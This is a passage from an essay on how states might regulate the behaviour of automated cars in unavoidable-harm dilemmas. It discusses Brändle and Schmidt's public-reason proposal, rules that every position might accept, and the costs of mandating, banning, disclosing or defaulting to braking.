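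Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, try to combine the two positions using Rawls's later work. Rawls thought that citizens of a free society will always hold different reasonable religions and philosophies. A state that regulates fundamental rights must therefore argue from beliefs that all reasonable citizens share, which he called an overlapping consensus. For cars, Brändle and Schmidt propose four steps:

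1. Find out, partly through surveys and existing law, which relevant beliefs citizens share.
2. Collect everything that bears on the question and look for conflicts.
3. Revise the beliefs to remove the conflicts, treating none of them as beyond revision.
4. Choose the most plausible system that results.

They think this would make a rule more stable than a bargain, which lasts only until one side grows stronger. Stability also matters to engineers, who have to design cars years ahead.

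Brändle and Schmidt give an example of a rule that such a process might produce, under which a car would keep its initial direction if it could not significantly reduce the risk to the least advantaged party. In the three-option case, this rule selects A, because A exposes each person crossing to a risk of 0.20 and both other options expose somebody to a higher risk. If the people crossing each faced a risk of 0.60, swerving onto the pavement (B) would cut the highest risk to 0.40, and the rule might allow it. The rule is an attractive compromise between maximin and the duty not to redirect harm, although they offer it only as an illustration.

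The third step is the difficult one. Most people believe both that every life counts equally and that nobody should drive at a person who was safe. These beliefs conflict in the three-option case, and reconciling them means deciding how large *k* should be, that is, how much the bystander's safety should count against the lives of the people crossing. Citizens who share both beliefs can still choose different values of *k*.

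Where people agree on too little, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding automated cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They see this as a stopgap. Traffic law relies on terms such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to turn into code, and copying human standards would lose society the chance to set better ones that only a machine could follow.

They also consider banning automated driving altogether, for instance if citizens could not agree on its values or if nobody could check that a learned system followed them. They worry that a Kantian might be unable to use cars with utilitarian software and would gradually lose access to transport. People outside the car have a stronger complaint, because such a car can hit them even if they never use one. But a ban would also need a justification that everybody could accept, since it would leave people exposed to the dangers of human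 driving.

### Rules that every position might accept

A legislature could start with rules that all sides already support. The most obvious is that a car should hit a parked van instead of a person, although the duty-of-care planner designed by D'Amato and colleagues would hit a child rather than scrape a car in the next lane. In ordinary driving, almost everyone also accepts small risks to people to save time and money, such as the risk from delivery vans going faster than 30 km/h. A law that puts people before property therefore has to specify how likely or serious an injury must be before the rule applies.

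The ban on weighing personal characteristics has wide support, but for different reasons. Hilgendorf supports it because he holds that every life has the highest value. People who want to minimise harm have a reason to oppose it, since it makes estimates of harm less accurate. So do supporters of Leben's version of maximin, which depends on each person's chance of survival. Both groups can accept the ban while age and health are hard to estimate from camera images, but their reasons for accepting it would weaken as the estimates improved. Their support is therefore less stable than the consensus that Brändle and Schmidt want.

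Supporters of the ban do not always mean the same thing by it. The European expert group suggested extra caution near young children and wheelchair users, which requires a car to notice age and disability. People disagree much more about whether software may use age to predict how someone will move or how badly a collision would hurt them than about the principle that it should not treat anybody's life as worth less.

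People may also agree more easily on what a car is allowed to do than on what it must do. In the case of the three children, a law that permits the car to steer towards one of them fits both Hilgendorf's view and Coca-Vila's, but a law that requires it to do so fits only Hilgendorf's.

None of these rules settles the three-option case. No option harms only property, age is not a factor, and the bystander is not already in the car's path. The manufacturer may choose any of the three options, so the state still has to decide whether to make that choice itself.

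### What each form of regulation does when it is wrong

A state could require a particular manoeuvre, ban one, make manufacturers disclose what their cars do, set a default that expires unless parliament renews it, or make no rule. The table is based on the assumptions that 1,000 dilemmas occur worldwide each year, that all of them are like the three-option case, and that every country adopts the same policy.

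| Form | If the moral view behind it is wrong | How the state can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to choose B | Cars kill about 400 bystanders a year whom they had no right to endanger | A new law and a software update |
| Ban on steering at anyone who was safe | Cars brake, and about 200 more people die each year than necessary | A new law, after manufacturers have tested the new manoeuvre |
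| Duty to disclose | The public knows what cars do, but they may go on doing it | Adding a rule based on what manufacturers reveal |
| Default of braking, with an expiry date | The same 200 extra deaths a year until the review | Letting the default lapse or replacing it |
| Silence | Manufacturers may make either mistake without anybody noticing | Finding out what cars do, then legislating |

An update can reach a whole fleet faster than parliaments can change a law, but neither can undo deaths that have already happened. If parliaments took three years to correct a mistake, the requirement would have killed about 1,200 bystanders and the ban would have led to about 600 extra deaths. These figures do not show that the ban is the safer mistake, because the requirement would also have saved 600 more people than it killed, which a consequentialist would count in its favour. To compare the mistakes,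 we again need to know how much worse it is to kill somebody who was safe.

If every manufacturer has to choose B, either every car is right or every car is wrong. If half the cars brake and half swerve, about 500 people die each year, and half the cars do the wrong thing whichever view is correct. Variety therefore protects against the worst outcome, but an official who thinks the two views equally likely to be correct should expect the same amount of wrongdoing as under a uniform rule. Variety also makes cars harder to predict, and a pedestrian's safety would depend on the brand of the approaching car. Regulators could compare the fleets to see whose software raises more false alarms, but they can't use accident statistics to determine whether killing the bystander was unjust.

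A duty to disclose is the easiest measure to defend, because people can support it whatever they think of B. The European expert group recommended tools for auditing the algorithms and a duty to explain a car's behaviour to a suitable body. Kriebitz and colleagues suggest that companies could report on safety in their audited sustainability reports. The information would be useful only if it included what a car does in a standard set of simulated scenes. But buyers could use this information to find the car that protects them best, and manufacturers will be reluctant to record deaths they foresee unless the law gives them some protection.

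If regulators set no rule, manufacturers will probably choose braking, so silence may not be as neutral as it looks. If they all choose braking, the result will be the same as under a ban, except that no parliament will have debated it or set a date to reconsider it.

Several sources support braking as the default. Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* recommends simple rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. It accepts that these rules will sometimes fail, because waiting for perfect ones would delay the larger benefits of automation. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also argues for braking rather than evasive action, in response to a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who conclude that a car may redirect danger to prevent greater harm. Hölzer points out that philosophers have never agreed on why turning the trolley is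 permissible but pushing the man off the bridge is not. He says we must either find a convincing explanation or stop relying on the judgement, as Thomson eventually did.

Hölzer's argument is weaker than it seems, because people can be right about a case without being able to explain why. Philosophers also have not agreed on why it would be wrong to turn the trolley. The practical reasons for braking, such as its tolerance of false alarms, are stronger. Braking is also the better hedge for anyone who thinks an uninvolved person's safety deserves more than double weight.

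A default rule risks becoming permanent. The European Union amended its approval rules in 2026 and left the clauses on unavoidable harm as they were. An expiry date would force legislators to review the rule, but they would need new evidence. They could ask how often genuine dilemmas arise, how often software detects people who are not there, and what drivers, cyclists and people who mostly walk think after discussing the case together. A manufacturer that wanted permission for B could then try to show that its cars raise few enough false alarms for the swerve to save lives. If it succeeded, this would remove the main practical objection to B, but a bystander's family could still say that the car had no right to turn towards someone who was safe.
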